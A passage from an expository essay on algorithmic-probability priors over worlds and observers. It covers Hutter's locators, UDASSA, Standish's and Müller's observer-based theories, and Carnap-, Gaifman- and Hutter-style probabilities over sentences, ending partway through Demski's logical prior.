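Specifying our place in the universe takes few bits compared with specifying its laws. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed. If they are numbered by age, 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out one of its eight planets, and 33 more pick out one of seven billion people, for a total of 111. He guesses that a naive program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take around 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long. On these figures, describing the laws and our place in a universe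 with 10^22 stars takes only slightly more bits than it would for a small universe.

The locator matters more when two theories are nearly equal in length. Hutter compares the geocentric and heliocentric models on the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric model describes the planets' motions as seen from the Earth, so its s is simple. The heliocentric model has a simpler q, but its s must convert positions around the Sun into directions in the Earth's sky. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better only if it saved more bits in q than it added in s. Errors add bits too, because a description of the data must include the corrections, and the heliocentric model also needs fewer bits for these. For a theory that gives only probabilities, the extra length in bits is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the actual observations.

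The scheme rests on assumptions that Hutter lists: an observer's experience is a single sequence of bits; there is an objective world, independent of any observer in it; both the world and the observer's access to it are computable; and the programs for the world and the observer are selected by chance, which makes shorter pairs more probable. Minimising the length gives one best pair. To get probabilities, one instead keeps every pair that fits the observer's experience and gives it the weight 2^−(ℓ(q)+ℓ(s)), as in Leuenberger's *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2017). The probability that the world has a given property is then the share of the total weight that belongs to pairs whose world has that property.

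### Weighting moments of experience

A group of amateurs had arrived at a similar proposal earlier, on an internet mailing list. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (1998) invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. He asked what a reasonable prior over them would be and suggested Schmidhuber's paper as a starting point. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai soon proposed an answer on the list himself. The cryptographer Hal Finney named it "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", which is shortened to UDASSA. His message *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) gives the fullest early statement of the proposal.

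The objects that receive weight in UDASSA are observer-moments. *Summary of UDASSA*, a revised version of Finney's message, defines an observer-moment as a stretch of someone's experience too short to contain any perceptible change. If a string a encodes such a moment, for example as a detailed scan of a brain, its weight is

m(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p that print a and stop

Under the self-selection assumption, you should regard your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

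No world appears in the formula. Worlds come in because of a conjecture about which programs are short. Finney strongly suspected that most of the weight of a moment like ours comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks the moment out of it. Leuenberger's figures suggest why. The capacity of a human brain is at least a petabyte, or about 10^16 bits, so a program that simply spelled out a randomly assembled brain state would be about that long. The brain states of people who have really existed have much shorter descriptions, because a program can generate the universe and then point to the person. If φ is the complete record of physical events, Leuenberger approximates the weight of a brain state a, up to a constant factor, as

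M(φ) × m(a given φ)

where the second factor sums the weights of the programs that print a when they can read φ. The first factor depends on the laws and the second on the locators.

### When the simplest laws are not the most probable

Suppose two sets of laws each produce a world containing an observer with exactly your experience, and each world has one locator short enough to matter.

| | Laws A | Laws B |
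|---|---|---|
| Length of the laws | 1,000 bits | 1,050 bits |
| Length of the locator | 100 bits | 20 bits |
| Total | 1,100 bits | 1,070 bits |
| Weight | 2^−1100 | 2^−1070 |

Under Schmidhuber's formula, h marks both worlds and the locators don't count, so world A is 2^50 (about a million billion) times as probable as world B. Once the locators count, B is 2^30 (about a billion) times as probable as A, because simpler laws shorten A's description by 50 bits but finding the observer takes 80 more bits in A than in B. The locators might differ by this much if A were 2^80 times as large as B and the observer were at an unremarkable spot.

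The result reverses again, in favour of world A, if A contains more than 2^30 observers with your experience, each with a separate 100-bit locator. With exactly 2^30, their weights add up to 2^−1070 and the two worlds are equally probable. A world's probability therefore depends on how simple its laws are, how many observers in it have your experience and how many bits a program needs to locate each one.

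Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, predicted from this reasoning that the universe should have simple laws, and that no much simpler program should produce observers nearly as easily. He also predicted that the universe should not be much bigger than it has to be for people to exist. This last prediction is weak if locators work like coordinates, because doubling the universe's volume then adds only one bit to the locator. Laws that are 11 bits shorter would more than make up for a universe a thousand times as large.

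### Very large worlds and copied observers

The strongest argument for giving observers with longer locators less probability comes from infinite worlds. A common alternative weights worlds by their complexity and then treats all the observers within a world equally. This fails if infinitely many of them have your experience, for the same reason that indifference fails over infinitely many worlds. Multiplying each world's probability by its number of observers also fails, because any world with infinitely many observers would become certain, whatever its laws.

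Locators avoid both results because, by Kraft's inequality, their weights have a finite sum. For example, an endless corridor might have identical rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a copy of you in each. A standard prefix-free code for whole numbers gives the length of the number, then the number itself. It uses 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits each for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and two more bits each time the room numbers double. The weights are 1/2 for room 1, 1/4 for the next two rooms together, 1/8 for the next four together, and so on. The weights of all the rooms add up to 1, and those of the first 1,023 rooms add up to 1,023/1,024. An infinite corridor is therefore hardly any more probable than one with 1,023 rooms, if their laws are equally simple.

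The same reasoning might also give little weight to observers who arise by accident. In a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations will occasionally produce a brain that has your exact memories and then falls apart, and such brains could eventually outnumber ordinary people. But they are so rare that nearly every locator of moderate length misses them. If locators work like coordinates, the combined weight of these brains is roughly the fraction of places and times at which one exists, regardless of how many there are in total.

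Copying also makes it hard to count observers. Suppose that a mind runs on a computer whose circuits are two atoms thick, and somebody slices the computer into two working halves, each one atom thick. One observer becomes two, but at no obvious moment. If locators point to atoms, the moment doesn't matter, because the total weight stays the same. Two locators point to the thick computer, one for each layer, and after the split one points to each half. Paul Christiano, who came up with the idea independently in 2011, found it attractive partly for such reasons. According to a note in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, the idea resolves some confusion about simulations and infinite cosmologies. However, it also gives a mind on thick circuits twice the weight of the same mind on thin ones, although the mind feels no different. Finney accepted consequences of this sort. He predicted that if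 people ever shrink or greatly speed up human minds, we should be surprised to find ourselves among those minds, unless there are enough of them to compensate.

Finney was more troubled by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits at every quantum event and each possible outcome occurs in some branch. A locator then has to specify the branch as well as the place, and the number of branches grows exponentially. Finney concluded that such a universe would contribute practically nothing to anyone's weight. But a theory in which only one outcome of each event occurs, truly at random, needs just as many extra bits. For N events with two equally likely outcomes each, it needs N bits to describe the history, the same number that the branching theory needs in the locator. Only a theory in which a short program generates outcomes that merely look random would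 need fewer. Finney saw this, and thought it weird that quantum events would have to be predetermined.

### More weight for observers who are easy to find

UDASSA can handle infinite worlds because it gives some observers less weight than others, and the main objection to it is that this inequality is arbitrary. Two people in the same world may have identical experiences and be equally real, but if one has a locator ten bits shorter, UDASSA makes it 1,024 times as probable that you are that one. The wiki page *UDASSA* points out that some places are easier to specify than others, so people next to a conspicuous landmark would have more weight, and someone's weight could even change as they walk around.

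A bet illustrates the problem. Suppose there are only rooms 1 and 2, each with a copy of you in it. Under the room code above, their weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so you should be 80% confident of being in room 1. Someone offers each copy a bet that wins $1 in room 1 and loses $3 in room 2. The expected gain is 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20, so you both accept. The copy in room 1 wins $1 and the copy in room 2 loses $3, so together you lose $2 each time the bet is repeated.

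This objection is almost as old as the idea. Discussing an earlier proposal of Dai's about the density of observers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom found it strange that observers' location in the universe should matter. Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, replied that the calculation has to converge. In an infinite universe, he could see this happening only if the universe repeats itself in every infinite dimension or some factor gives less weight to more distant places.

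Dai's reply seems right for an infinite world, because any probabilities over infinitely many separate observers must be unequal. But the reply gives no reason for inequality between two rooms, and it doesn't explain why program length should determine who counts for more. Some defenders respond that the weights measure how much one cares about each observer and are not beliefs about who one is. They then no longer have to explain how a room number could influence which person you are, but caring four times as much about the person in room 1 looks like favouritism.

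Another reply is that nobody knows which locators are shortest, so a sensible person would treat the two rooms alike in practice. This gives the intuitive answer for two rooms, but it cannot be extended very far. The more evenly one spreads the weight over observers, the more a world gains from having many of them. Treating observers more equally therefore gives less protection against very large worlds, and a defender has to say at what number of observers the inequality should begin.

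### Which locators are short

The room code was one choice among many. A locator could identify you by coordinates in space and time, by your position in a list of stars, or as the outcome of a random draw from all observers. These methods give different answers to simple questions.

In Sleeping Beauty, a standard puzzle about self-location, Beauty falls asleep and somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes once, on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of the earlier waking. The puzzle is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads. Philosophers have argued for both 1/3 and 1/2 for decades. The wiki page *UDASSA* explains that the answer depends on the locators. If all three possible wakings have locators of the same length, each has the same weight and the probability of heads is 1/3. If a locator instead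 uses one bit for the result of the toss and, after tails, another bit for the day, the locators for the tails wakings are one bit longer. The heads waking then has a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking has 1/4, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

One can reply that UDASSA doesn't require choosing a single rule for sampling observers. King notes in *UDASSA*, a page with the same title on another site, that UDASSA can differ from any other such rule only by a limited factor, which depends on the other rule's complexity. This is domination again, with a factor of about 2^k if a k-bit program implements the other rule. So a believer in UDASSA assigns some weight to every such rule and can learn which ones predict well.

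The reply is sound but helps little with questions of this kind. A factor of 2^k is harmless when a long run of observations can overwhelm it, as in Solomonoff's setting. In Sleeping Beauty the disagreement is over a factor of two, and no further observations arrive to settle it. Even an expert would have to guess which locators are shortest on some universal machine, and could easily guess the ones that support the answer they already favored. Dai later gave up the position, and in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai 2007) calls it flawed, partly because it rules out worlds that no program can compute, but useful as a stepping stone.

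There is also no proof that the shortest program for an experience divides into separate parts for the laws and the locator, in the way the examples suggest. The locator might reuse some of the bits that specify the laws, for instance as a coordinate, and then the program's length would no longer be the sum of the two parts' lengths. Leuenberger's formula allows for this, because its locators can read the entire record φ. But a locator's length then depends on the world it belongs to, so one cannot calculate it once and use it for every set of laws.

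### Why be an observer at all

Finney raised a more basic question about his own principle. If you are more likely to be an object with a large weight, you might expect to be a table, or the number 3, which has a very short program. He answered that being a table is so unlike human consciousness that we should compare ourselves only with objects of similar nature and complexity. This brings back the problem with h, because someone has to decide which objects are similar enough. Leuenberger keeps the weight of the other strings but argues that they make no difference to our decisions, because most of them probably feel nothing and our actions can hardly affect them. His answer may be enough for making choices, but it doesn't explain why we are people.

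The same question affects the length of the locators. A physical theory already has terms for particles and positions, so a locator that picks out a single particle can be very short. A locator for what a person experiences must be much longer, because the program has to find the brain, follow it as it moves and exchanges atoms with its surroundings, and turn the motions of particles into a record of what the person sees. Hutter includes these instructions in s, but his 111 bits cover only the choice of star, planet and person. The omission hardly matters when comparing two people in the same world, since both need much the same instructions, but the instructions may differ in length between worlds with different laws. In the example with laws A and B, a difference of only 31 bits would be enough to make A the more probable world again.

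## Probabilities that start from the observer

A program that generates a whole world still has to find the observer in it, and that search causes most of the problems with locators. Two theories avoid the search by starting with the observer. Russell Standish, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, treats a world as what an observer reads into a random string. Markus Müller, a physicist at the Institute for Quantum Optics and Quantum Information in Vienna, treats a world as a regularity in how an observer's state changes.

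### An observer reading random strings

Standish (2018), in *Why Occam's Razor*, a paper that had circulated since at least 2005, starts from all infinite strings of zeros and ones, weighted as if each bit came from a fair coin toss. Specifying the complete set takes no bits, so Standish regards it as containing no information and as equivalent to nothing. He has observers interpret the strings, instead of using a universal machine to turn programs into worlds as Schmidhuber did.

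An observer, in this theory, is a map O. It reads a string from the beginning and, after a finite number of bits, attaches a meaning to it, which is roughly what the observer takes itself to be seeing. Later bits make no difference. If the observer stops after n bits, every string that shares those n bits has the same meaning, and together these strings have probability 2^−n. Several beginnings can lead to the same meaning s, so their probabilities add up:

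P_O(s) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the beginnings p at which O settles on s

Suppose that someone looking at the sky has only three meanings available.

| Beginning | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | clear sky | 1/2 |
| 100, 101 or 110 | bird | 3/8 |
| 111 | dragon | 1/8 |

All beginnings of the same length are equally probable, but a clear sky is four times as probable as a dragon because the sky takes one bit and the dragon takes three. Standish defines the complexity of a meaning as −log₂ P_O(s), which gives 1 bit for the sky, about 1.4 for the bird and 3 for the dragon. The bird's complexity is less than 3 bits because the observer doesn't distinguish between three versions of it. Standish concludes that we should expect to live in one of the simplest worlds that can contain observers, which would explain why Occam's razor works.

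But if complexity means this, simple meanings are probable by definition. An observer who always read two bits, and attached a different meaning to each of the four results, would find all four equally simple. The conclusion has content only if this complexity agrees with some independent measure. Standish points out that it agrees with Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, if O is a universal machine. However, he also requires O to finish on every string, since an observer who could not complete an observation would cease to exist. No universal machine always finishes. A map that always finishes can have only finitely many stopping points. If it had infinitely many, one could build a string bit by bit, always choosing a bit that leaves infinitely many stopping points ahead, and O would read that string for ever. Such a map therefore has finitely many meanings, and it favours those the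 observer recognises quickly, which need not have short programs.

### Finney's questions

In June 2005, on Dai's mailing list, Finney sent Standish a long series of questions about the paper. He was concerned that the factor 2^(−ℓ(p)) appeared without much motivation, which left open whether Standish had derived the universal prior or assumed it. Standish replied that the factor is just the measure of all strings with a given beginning. That is right if the strings come from tosses of a fair coin. But this assumption is stronger than the paper's statement that "no particular string is more likely than any other", because tosses of a biased coin also give every infinite string the same probability, zero. Standish needs all beginnings of the same length to be equally probable, which is the indifference among input strings that Rathmanner and Hutter also assumed.

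Finney also pointed out that the paper's sum would not converge, because it ran over infinite strings and uncountably many of them can share a meaning. Standish agreed and restricted the sum to finite beginnings, as in the formula above.

Standish explained that the map O never revises a meaning once it has attached one to a string, and that a string on which O never settles does no harm because it contributes zero measure. This answer relaxes the requirement that O always finish, and would allow O to be universal. But although each single string has measure zero, the strings that never lead to a result on a universal machine have a positive total weight, like the silent programs in M. The theory doesn't cover what an observer would experience on them.

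When asked whether observers read the strings or live in them, Standish answered that they read them. He said that descriptions of observers also appear in the strings because of the anthropic principle, which he assumes and calls a mystery. He did not think it meaningful to ask where the observers actually live. The formula includes only the reader, O, so nothing in it makes O resemble the observer that the string describes.

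### Order and noise

If every string exists, disorderly worlds vastly outnumber orderly ones, so it is puzzling that ours stays orderly. Standish's answer begins with evolution. Animals have to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock quickly and from imperfect data, so they rely on a few bits and ignore noise in the rest. But for a fire-breathing dragon to condense out of the air, a string would have to specify the states of some 10^30 molecules, which is extremely improbable.

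The two halves of this answer don't fit together well. An observer who recognises a lion from a few features could presumably recognise a dragon the same way, and then the number of molecules is irrelevant. The coin tosses also make prediction difficult, because the bits an observer has read have no bearing on the next one, and with probability 1 the unread part of the string has no computable pattern. Standish told Finney that observers sample the strings repeatedly, and that successive states can differ in only finitely many bits. But a meaning depends on only finitely many bits, so such a change can turn any meaning into any other. Any similarity between today and tomorrow therefore has to come from O, which the theory doesn't specify.

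### The chance of the next state

Müller treats the chances of an observer's next state, given the current one, as fundamental and derives the world from them. Physicists normally predict an observation by working out what happens in the world and where the observer is in it. Müller starts from the observer instead because this method fails for some questions. Suppose a dying patient has paid to have her brain scanned and later simulated on a computer, and wants to know whether she will wake up in the simulation. A complete physical account of her body and the computer would not answer her question, and neither would asking the simulated person, who would say yes either way.

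Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, encodes each momentary experience, memories included, as a binary string. Arrows lead from each string to the experiences that could follow it. A bat might next see a golden rock materialise in its cave, but it could not next be a politician on a state visit, with all the politician's memories. (Müller then argues that one can allow every arrow, because the probabilities make such leaps extremely unlikely.) After the experiences x₁, …, xₙ, the chance that y comes next is

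P(y given x₁, …, xₙ)

where P extends M_norm, the normalised version of M, from single bits to sequences of strings. P is an objective chance, whatever the observer believes.

Müller saw a major weakness in this postulate, because it makes the chance depend on the observer's whole history. If there is no underlying world to preserve the past, only the observer's memory can do so, and that memory is part of the present state xₙ. The next state should therefore depend on xₙ alone, but he knew of no universal prior with that form. Müller's *Law without law*, a technical paper first posted in 2017 and later revised, avoids the problem with a simplified model, now called the bit model. In this model, an observer's state is a binary string that grows by one bit at a time and never loses any. The present state then contains the whole history, so it no longer matters whether the chance depends on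 the history or on the present state. The drawback is that observers in this model never forget anything.

Müller (2026), in *Algorithmic Idealism*, states the postulates as he had originally wanted them. There is a set of self states, the patterns that one can be at a given moment, and everything about an agent's past and future depends on its present self state. If you are in state x now, each possible next state y has an objective likelihood, which a universal method of induction determines. Müller drops the 2017 version's dependence on history and its lasting observers, since only momentary states are now basic. He also drops its definite formula. The method of induction might be algorithmic probability or something else, and it may yield a set of probabilities instead of one. Sienicki (2024), in *Algorithmic Idealism I*, an assessment revised in August 2026, therefore regards the result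 as a framework and not a completed theory. The framework's theorems still come from the bit model.

### How a world emerges

Müller calls the central theorem "inverse Solomonoff induction". Suppose that M_norm really determines the chances of each new bit, and let μ be any computable probability measure. Then, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)),

M_norm(b given x₁…xₙ) − μ(b given x₁…xₙ) → 0 as n grows

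for both values of the next bit b. The result follows from domination. Let C be the set of infinite sequences on which the two predictions converge. By Solomonoff's theorem, μ gives C probability 1. M_norm gives every set of sequences at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, so it gives C at least 2^(−K(μ)).

When this convergence happens, the probabilities of what the observer will experience next are almost the same as if a program for μ were producing the observations. Such a program starts in a simple state and changes by fixed rules, with some chance events. It also has working memory that the observer never sees but that affects what comes next, much as a car behind a bend affects what a pedestrian will experience next. Müller identifies this process with the external world. His earlier essay *Mind before matter* (2018) adds that we can still call the process the cause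 of our experiences, and explain them by brains and evolution, even though the process isn't fundamental.

The theorem is weaker than this interpretation might suggest, because it only guarantees each computable world a minimum probability, and the minimum for our world is tiny. If the laws and our place among them took 16,000 bits, which is about Hutter's guess for the laws, the minimum would be 2^−16,000. The highest minimums belong to processes that could not contain observers, such as endless zeros or endless coin tosses. To explain why we see physics and not one of these, Müller has to start from a state that already contains a rich record of experience, and then rely on ordinary induction from that record. In 2017 he also did not know whether the chances must converge to some computable measure with probability 1.

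### Agreement between observers

So far, each observer has a private world. Suppose Alice's world contains Bob. The laws of her world give a probability to each thing that the Bob she sees might experience next. Müller's postulate separately gives the probabilities of what Bob himself will experience next, which depend only on Bob's state. Nothing guarantees in advance that the two sets of probabilities agree. If they didn't, Alice could be almost certain of seeing Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow while Bob himself had little chance of seeing it.

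Müller proves that the two sets of chances converge, with probability 1 according to the laws of Alice's world. He assumes that her world is computable and that Bob's record there grows for ever without erasure. The proof applies Solomonoff's theorem, with Alice's world as the unknown source of Bob's data. The earlier bound on prediction errors suggests that real people have enough data for the chances to nearly agree. If the program for Bob's experiences took 160,000 bits, the expected total squared error would be at most about 55,000, so on average the two chances would differ by more than 0.1 for fewer than six million of his bits. Leuenberger puts a brain's capacity at 10^16 bits or more. Even if the program were a thousand times as long, to allow for the instructions that read Bob's brain, the chances would differ by that much for fewer than one bit in a million.

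Agreement can fail if Bob's state contains too little information to reveal the laws of Alice's world. Müller calls such an observer a probabilistic changeling. A deliberate intervention can also produce one. Suppose you simulate a world, watch an inhabitant called Charlie on your screen, and then place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The figure on your screen will be astonished. But the probabilities of what Charlie experiences next depend on her state before the rabbit arrived, and that state supports a world without rabbits in spacesuits. According to Müller, she will most likely go on living in that world, and the astonished figure represents a much less probable continuation.

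### Boltzmann brains and copies

Müller applies the same reasoning to the accidental brains of the previous section, which cosmologists call Boltzmann brains. In some cosmological models they outnumber ordinary brains, perhaps by a factor of 10^100. Müller objects to the inference that you are therefore probably one of them and will soon see something very strange. He argues that physics supplies only the numbers of brains, and that the inference also assumes you are equally likely to be any brain in your state, which is not part of physics.

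In his theory you are the state itself, which both kinds of brain realise, so there is no answer to which brain you are. What happens next depends on induction from your state. Your memories fit a planet with stable laws, and describing more of the same takes less additional information than describing a sudden burst of radiation. You should therefore expect life on Earth to continue, however many Boltzmann brains there are. The 2017 paper supports this with a theorem about any computable yes-or-no test of the observer's history for which both answers always remain possible. Given n yes answers in a row, the probability of another yes exceeds 1 − 1/n for all but finitely many n. One such test could be whether the observer's experience is typical of a planet.

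The phrase "all but finitely many" limits the theorem's use for predictions now, since an actual observer has a finite record and can't know whether it is long enough. Müller also counts a result as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine, and he acknowledges that a suitable machine can give a single next bit almost any probability. (One must then keep that machine, so this can't be repeated at will.) The theory therefore supports the claim that strange experiences will become rare in the long run better than the claim that none will occur in the next minute. Müller also notes a reply available to the ordinary view, the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that a theory which implies that you are a Boltzmann brain undermines your reasons for believing it. Sienicki reports that, in a joint 2026 paper, Kelvin McQueen, who defends a fundamental external world, disputes both the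 coherence of Müller's model and its solution to this problem.

A similar question arises if a machine scans you, destroys the original and makes several copies. Giving each copy an equal chance seems natural, but this rule fails if there are infinitely many copies, each slightly less like you than the one before. In Müller's theory, the number of copies does not matter, and the chance of each continuation depends on how readily it follows from your state before the scan. This avoids the problem with infinitely many copies, but it gives no definite answer even in the simplest case, where one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room, because different universal machines can favour different colours.

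Müller's slides for a 2026 talk include a harder version that he devised with Caroline Jones. Two copies of a woman called Freya wake, one in a blue room and one in a green room. The experimenters then erase each copy's memory of her room and merge the copies into one person. The bit model cannot represent this experiment, because its states never lose information.

### What the theories add and what they leave open

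Standish claims that his theory yields the linear structure of quantum mechanics, which physicists normally take as an axiom. He assumes that observers exist in time, that each experiences a random member of a set of possibilities, and that the possibilities have complex numbers as weights. He justifies complex weights by arguing that they are the most general, and that we should expect to observe the most general structures compatible with our existence. This is a substantial extra assumption, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier conclusion that we should expect the simplest world.

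Müller's theory differs more sharply from the ordinary view. It implies that shutting down an isolated simulation does not end the lives in it, because the chances of its inhabitants never depended on the computer. As for the dying patient, she may wake in a simulated world if that world is simple enough, but a complicated paradise built to her wishes is improbable. She may not have needed to pay for the simulation either. (Sienicki warns against concluding that switching off a simulation is harmless, since the theory has no account of moral status.)

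Only the person concerned could check such predictions. Müller argues that if a theory's public predictions succeed, we can trust its private ones too. But his theory is designed to agree with any successful computable physics in ordinary laboratory situations, so its success there is equally good evidence that a real, computable world produces our observations. That view doesn't imply that Charlie escapes the rabbit. Explaining a public fact that physics merely assumes would be better evidence for Müller's theory. He has a preliminary result suggesting that his approach could explain certain quantum correlations that have no classical explanation, but it relies on observers who lose information, and he hasn't yet built a model that allows this. If every workable model turned out to predict a purely classical world, he would consider the theory refuted.

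Neither theory determines much about the parts of a world that nobody observes. In Standish's theory, the unread bits have the probabilities of coin tosses, so almost every world is noise beyond what its observer has read. Müller's theory gives probabilities only to an observer's states. In the toy language of the first section, the observer's chances are the same in the worlds of 0 and 111. For Müller, then, there is no fact about which of the two worlds the observer is in, and the second region in the world of 111 has no probability.

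## Probabilities for sentences about the world

The most direct way to give a probability to "There is a second region" is to assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language that describes the possible worlds. A property is then a sentence of that language, true in some worlds and false in others. The language has predicates, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", the quantifiers "every" and "some", and names for at least some individuals. Carnap, whose work prompted Solomonoff's own, was the first to develop this approach systematically.

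### Carnap's state descriptions

A state description specifies whether each predicate applies to each named individual. With two individuals, a and b, and one predicate F (for example, "is black"), there are four state descriptions. Carnap used state descriptions as possible worlds (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Inductive Logic*). A sentence's probability is the total weight of the state descriptions in which it is true, and Carnap had to choose those weights.

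| State | Equal weights | Carnap's m* |
|---|---|---|
| a and b are both F | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| only a is F | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| only b is F | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| neither is F | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Equal weights make learning impossible. The probability that b is F is 1/2 at the start. If a turns out to be F, the probability that b is F is then 1/4 ÷ 1/2, which is still 1/2. This equal weighting is the indifference about exact sequences described in the first section.

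The measure m* groups together the states that differ only in which individuals are F. It gives each group the same probability and divides that probability equally among the states in the group. Under m*, the probability that a and b are both F is 1/3, so finding that a is F raises the probability that b is F from 1/2 to (1/3) ÷ (1/2), or 2/3. With four individuals there are 16 states in five groups. The state in which all four are F is alone in its group and has probability 1/5, while each of the six states with two Fs has probability 1/30. Because m* gives more probability to uniform states, finding that one individual is F makes it more probable that another is.

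Carnap required every state to have a positive weight and individuals to be interchangeable, but equal weights also meet both requirements. He chose m* as the simplest option that allows learning from experience. He didn't claim it was the best, and he later studied families of alternatives.

m* gives laws low probability when there are many individuals. With n individuals there are n + 1 groups, so "all n are F" has probability 1/(n+1), which is 1/101 for a hundred individuals and about one in a million for a million. Carnap treated a law about infinitely many individuals as the limit of these cases, so "everything is F" has probability zero and no evidence can raise it. For a single predicate, m* is the same as the uniform prior over the contents of an urn, discussed earlier. Under that prior, the next instance can become almost certain to be F while the probability of the law stays at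 zero.

Carnap replied that what matters is the probability of the next instance. Jaakko Hintikka and others later suggested ways to give laws a positive probability. (Hilary Putnam raised a separate objection, that every computable measure of this kind fails to confirm some computable regularity.)

### Universal sentences as limits

Putnam reports in *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages* that critics also faulted Carnap for defining his measure only for extremely simple languages. The logician Haim Gaifman extended the approach to full first-order languages, which can quantify over individuals without restriction.

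Gaifman and Snir (1982) give the richest version in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. Their language consists of arithmetic and a few empirical predicates. All worlds have the same natural numbers and arithmetic and differ only in which numbers satisfy the empirical predicates. If B(n) means that the nth ball drawn is black, a world is an endless sequence of black and non-black balls. One can state in this language that infinitely many balls are black, that some program prints the sequence, or that the sequence is a typical result of tossing a fair coin.

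A probability over these sentences must give 1 to any sentence that is true in every world, and it must add up over sentences that cannot be true together. It must also satisfy what later authors call Gaifman's condition:

P(every x is φ) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)) as n grows

The left-hand side can't exceed the right-hand side, because the law implies each of the finite conjunctions. Under Gaifman's condition, it can't be smaller either. Suppose the probability that the first n balls are all black falls towards 0.3 as n grows. Then "every ball is black" has probability exactly 0.3, and there is probability 0 that balls 0, 1, 2 and so on are all black and yet some ball is not.

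Under this condition, a prior's probabilities for statements about finitely many balls determine its probability for every sentence in the language. For example, "infinitely many balls are black" means that after every position there is another black ball. Its probability is the limit of the probability that each of the first n positions has a black ball between it and position m, taking m to infinity first and then n. Solomonoff's M gave only a range of probabilities for this property, because some programs stop producing output. Here every sentence is either true or false in each world, so its probability and that of its negation add up to 1.

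Gaifman and Snir also prove a result about an observer who makes an endless series of tests that could together tell any two worlds apart. With probability 1, the observer's probability for each sentence tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. Two such observers will also come to agree on all sentences at once, provided that neither starts by ruling out something that the other allows. But "with probability 1" refers to the observer's own prior, and the theorem gives no limit on how long the convergence takes. Someone in the toy world of description 0 can never distinguish it from the world of 111, so their tests don't meet the theorem's condition, and it doesn't guarantee that they will learn whether there is a second region.

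A major drawback of Gaifman's condition is that it requires a prior to assign probability 1 to every true statement of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, each of its instances can be checked by simple calculation and has probability 1, so the conjecture must have probability 1 as well. If it is false, its probability must be 0. The prior must assign the correct value even if no one has found a proof. No program could compute, or even approximate, all of these probabilities.

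### A prior that can confirm every law

Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability zero to sentences that are true in some world. They show that every prior definable in the language of arithmetic is dogmatic, because it gives probability zero to the sentence that, for every n, ball n is black exactly if the nth arithmetical sentence is true. A definable prior that gave this sentence positive probability could be used to define arithmetical truth in that language, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The definable priors include every computable prior and the normalised version of M. A definable prior can always be made less dogmatic, but only by making its definition more complex.

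If definability doesn't matter, a prior with no such gaps does exist. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, prove this for higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. They wanted a prior under which the probability of any true law tends to 1 as its instances come in. Since a law implies its instances,

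P(law given n instances) = P(law) / P(n instances)

This ratio tends to 1 only if the denominator decreases to P(law), which is Gaifman's condition, and P(law) is above zero, which means the prior is not dogmatic about the law.

A sentence can be true in a possible world and still get probability zero under Gaifman's condition, if that world contains objects without names. Suppose a language has only one name, a, and consider the sentence "a is black, and something is not black". It is true in a world with two objects where a is black and the other, unnamed object is not. But the only instance that can be stated in the language is "a is black and a is not black", which has probability zero, so Gaifman's condition gives the whole sentence probability zero. Hutter and colleagues therefore require a positive probability only for sentences that are true in some "separating" world. A world is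 separating if any two predicates of the language that differ on some object also differ on an object that has a name.

The prior is built from a list of all the sentences that are true in some separating world, with one such world chosen for each sentence. The world chosen for the ith sentence gets a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so the weights add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true. Each sentence on the list gets at least the weight of its own world, and Gaifman's condition holds because every chosen world is separating. Other positive weights would work too. Weights that halve with each extra bit in the sentence, for example, would give a universal prior with sentences in place of programs.

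This proves that suitable priors exist but gives no reason to prefer any one of them. It leaves open which world to pick for each sentence. The world for "the first ball is black" could be one where every later ball is white, or one where the colours follow the digits of pi.

A computer couldn't follow this method either, because no program can decide which sentences belong on the list. Hutter and colleagues give a more general recipe that takes the sentences one at a time and splits the probability of each combination so far between the next sentence and its negation. They point out that this isn't an algorithm either, since no general procedure can tell which combinations are satisfiable. But if a combination implies a contradiction, a program that searches long enough will find it, and can then withdraw the probability it had given to that combination. Two other proposals use this fact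 to construct priors that a computer can at least approximate.

### Building a theory from random sentences

M is unsuitable for assigning probabilities to sentences, even though a sentence can be written as a string of bits. Suppose the observer encodes the known truths as bits and uses M to predict how the string continues. *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), in which Abram Demski set out his alternative, explains that these predictions don't account for what the sentences imply. Even when the string already says that A is true, M assigns some probability to a continuation that says A is false.

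Demski's prior builds consistency in. Hahn, in notes from a workshop on the subject, describes the procedure:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−length).
2. Keep drawing in the same way, but never accept a sentence that contradicts the earlier ones or follows from them.

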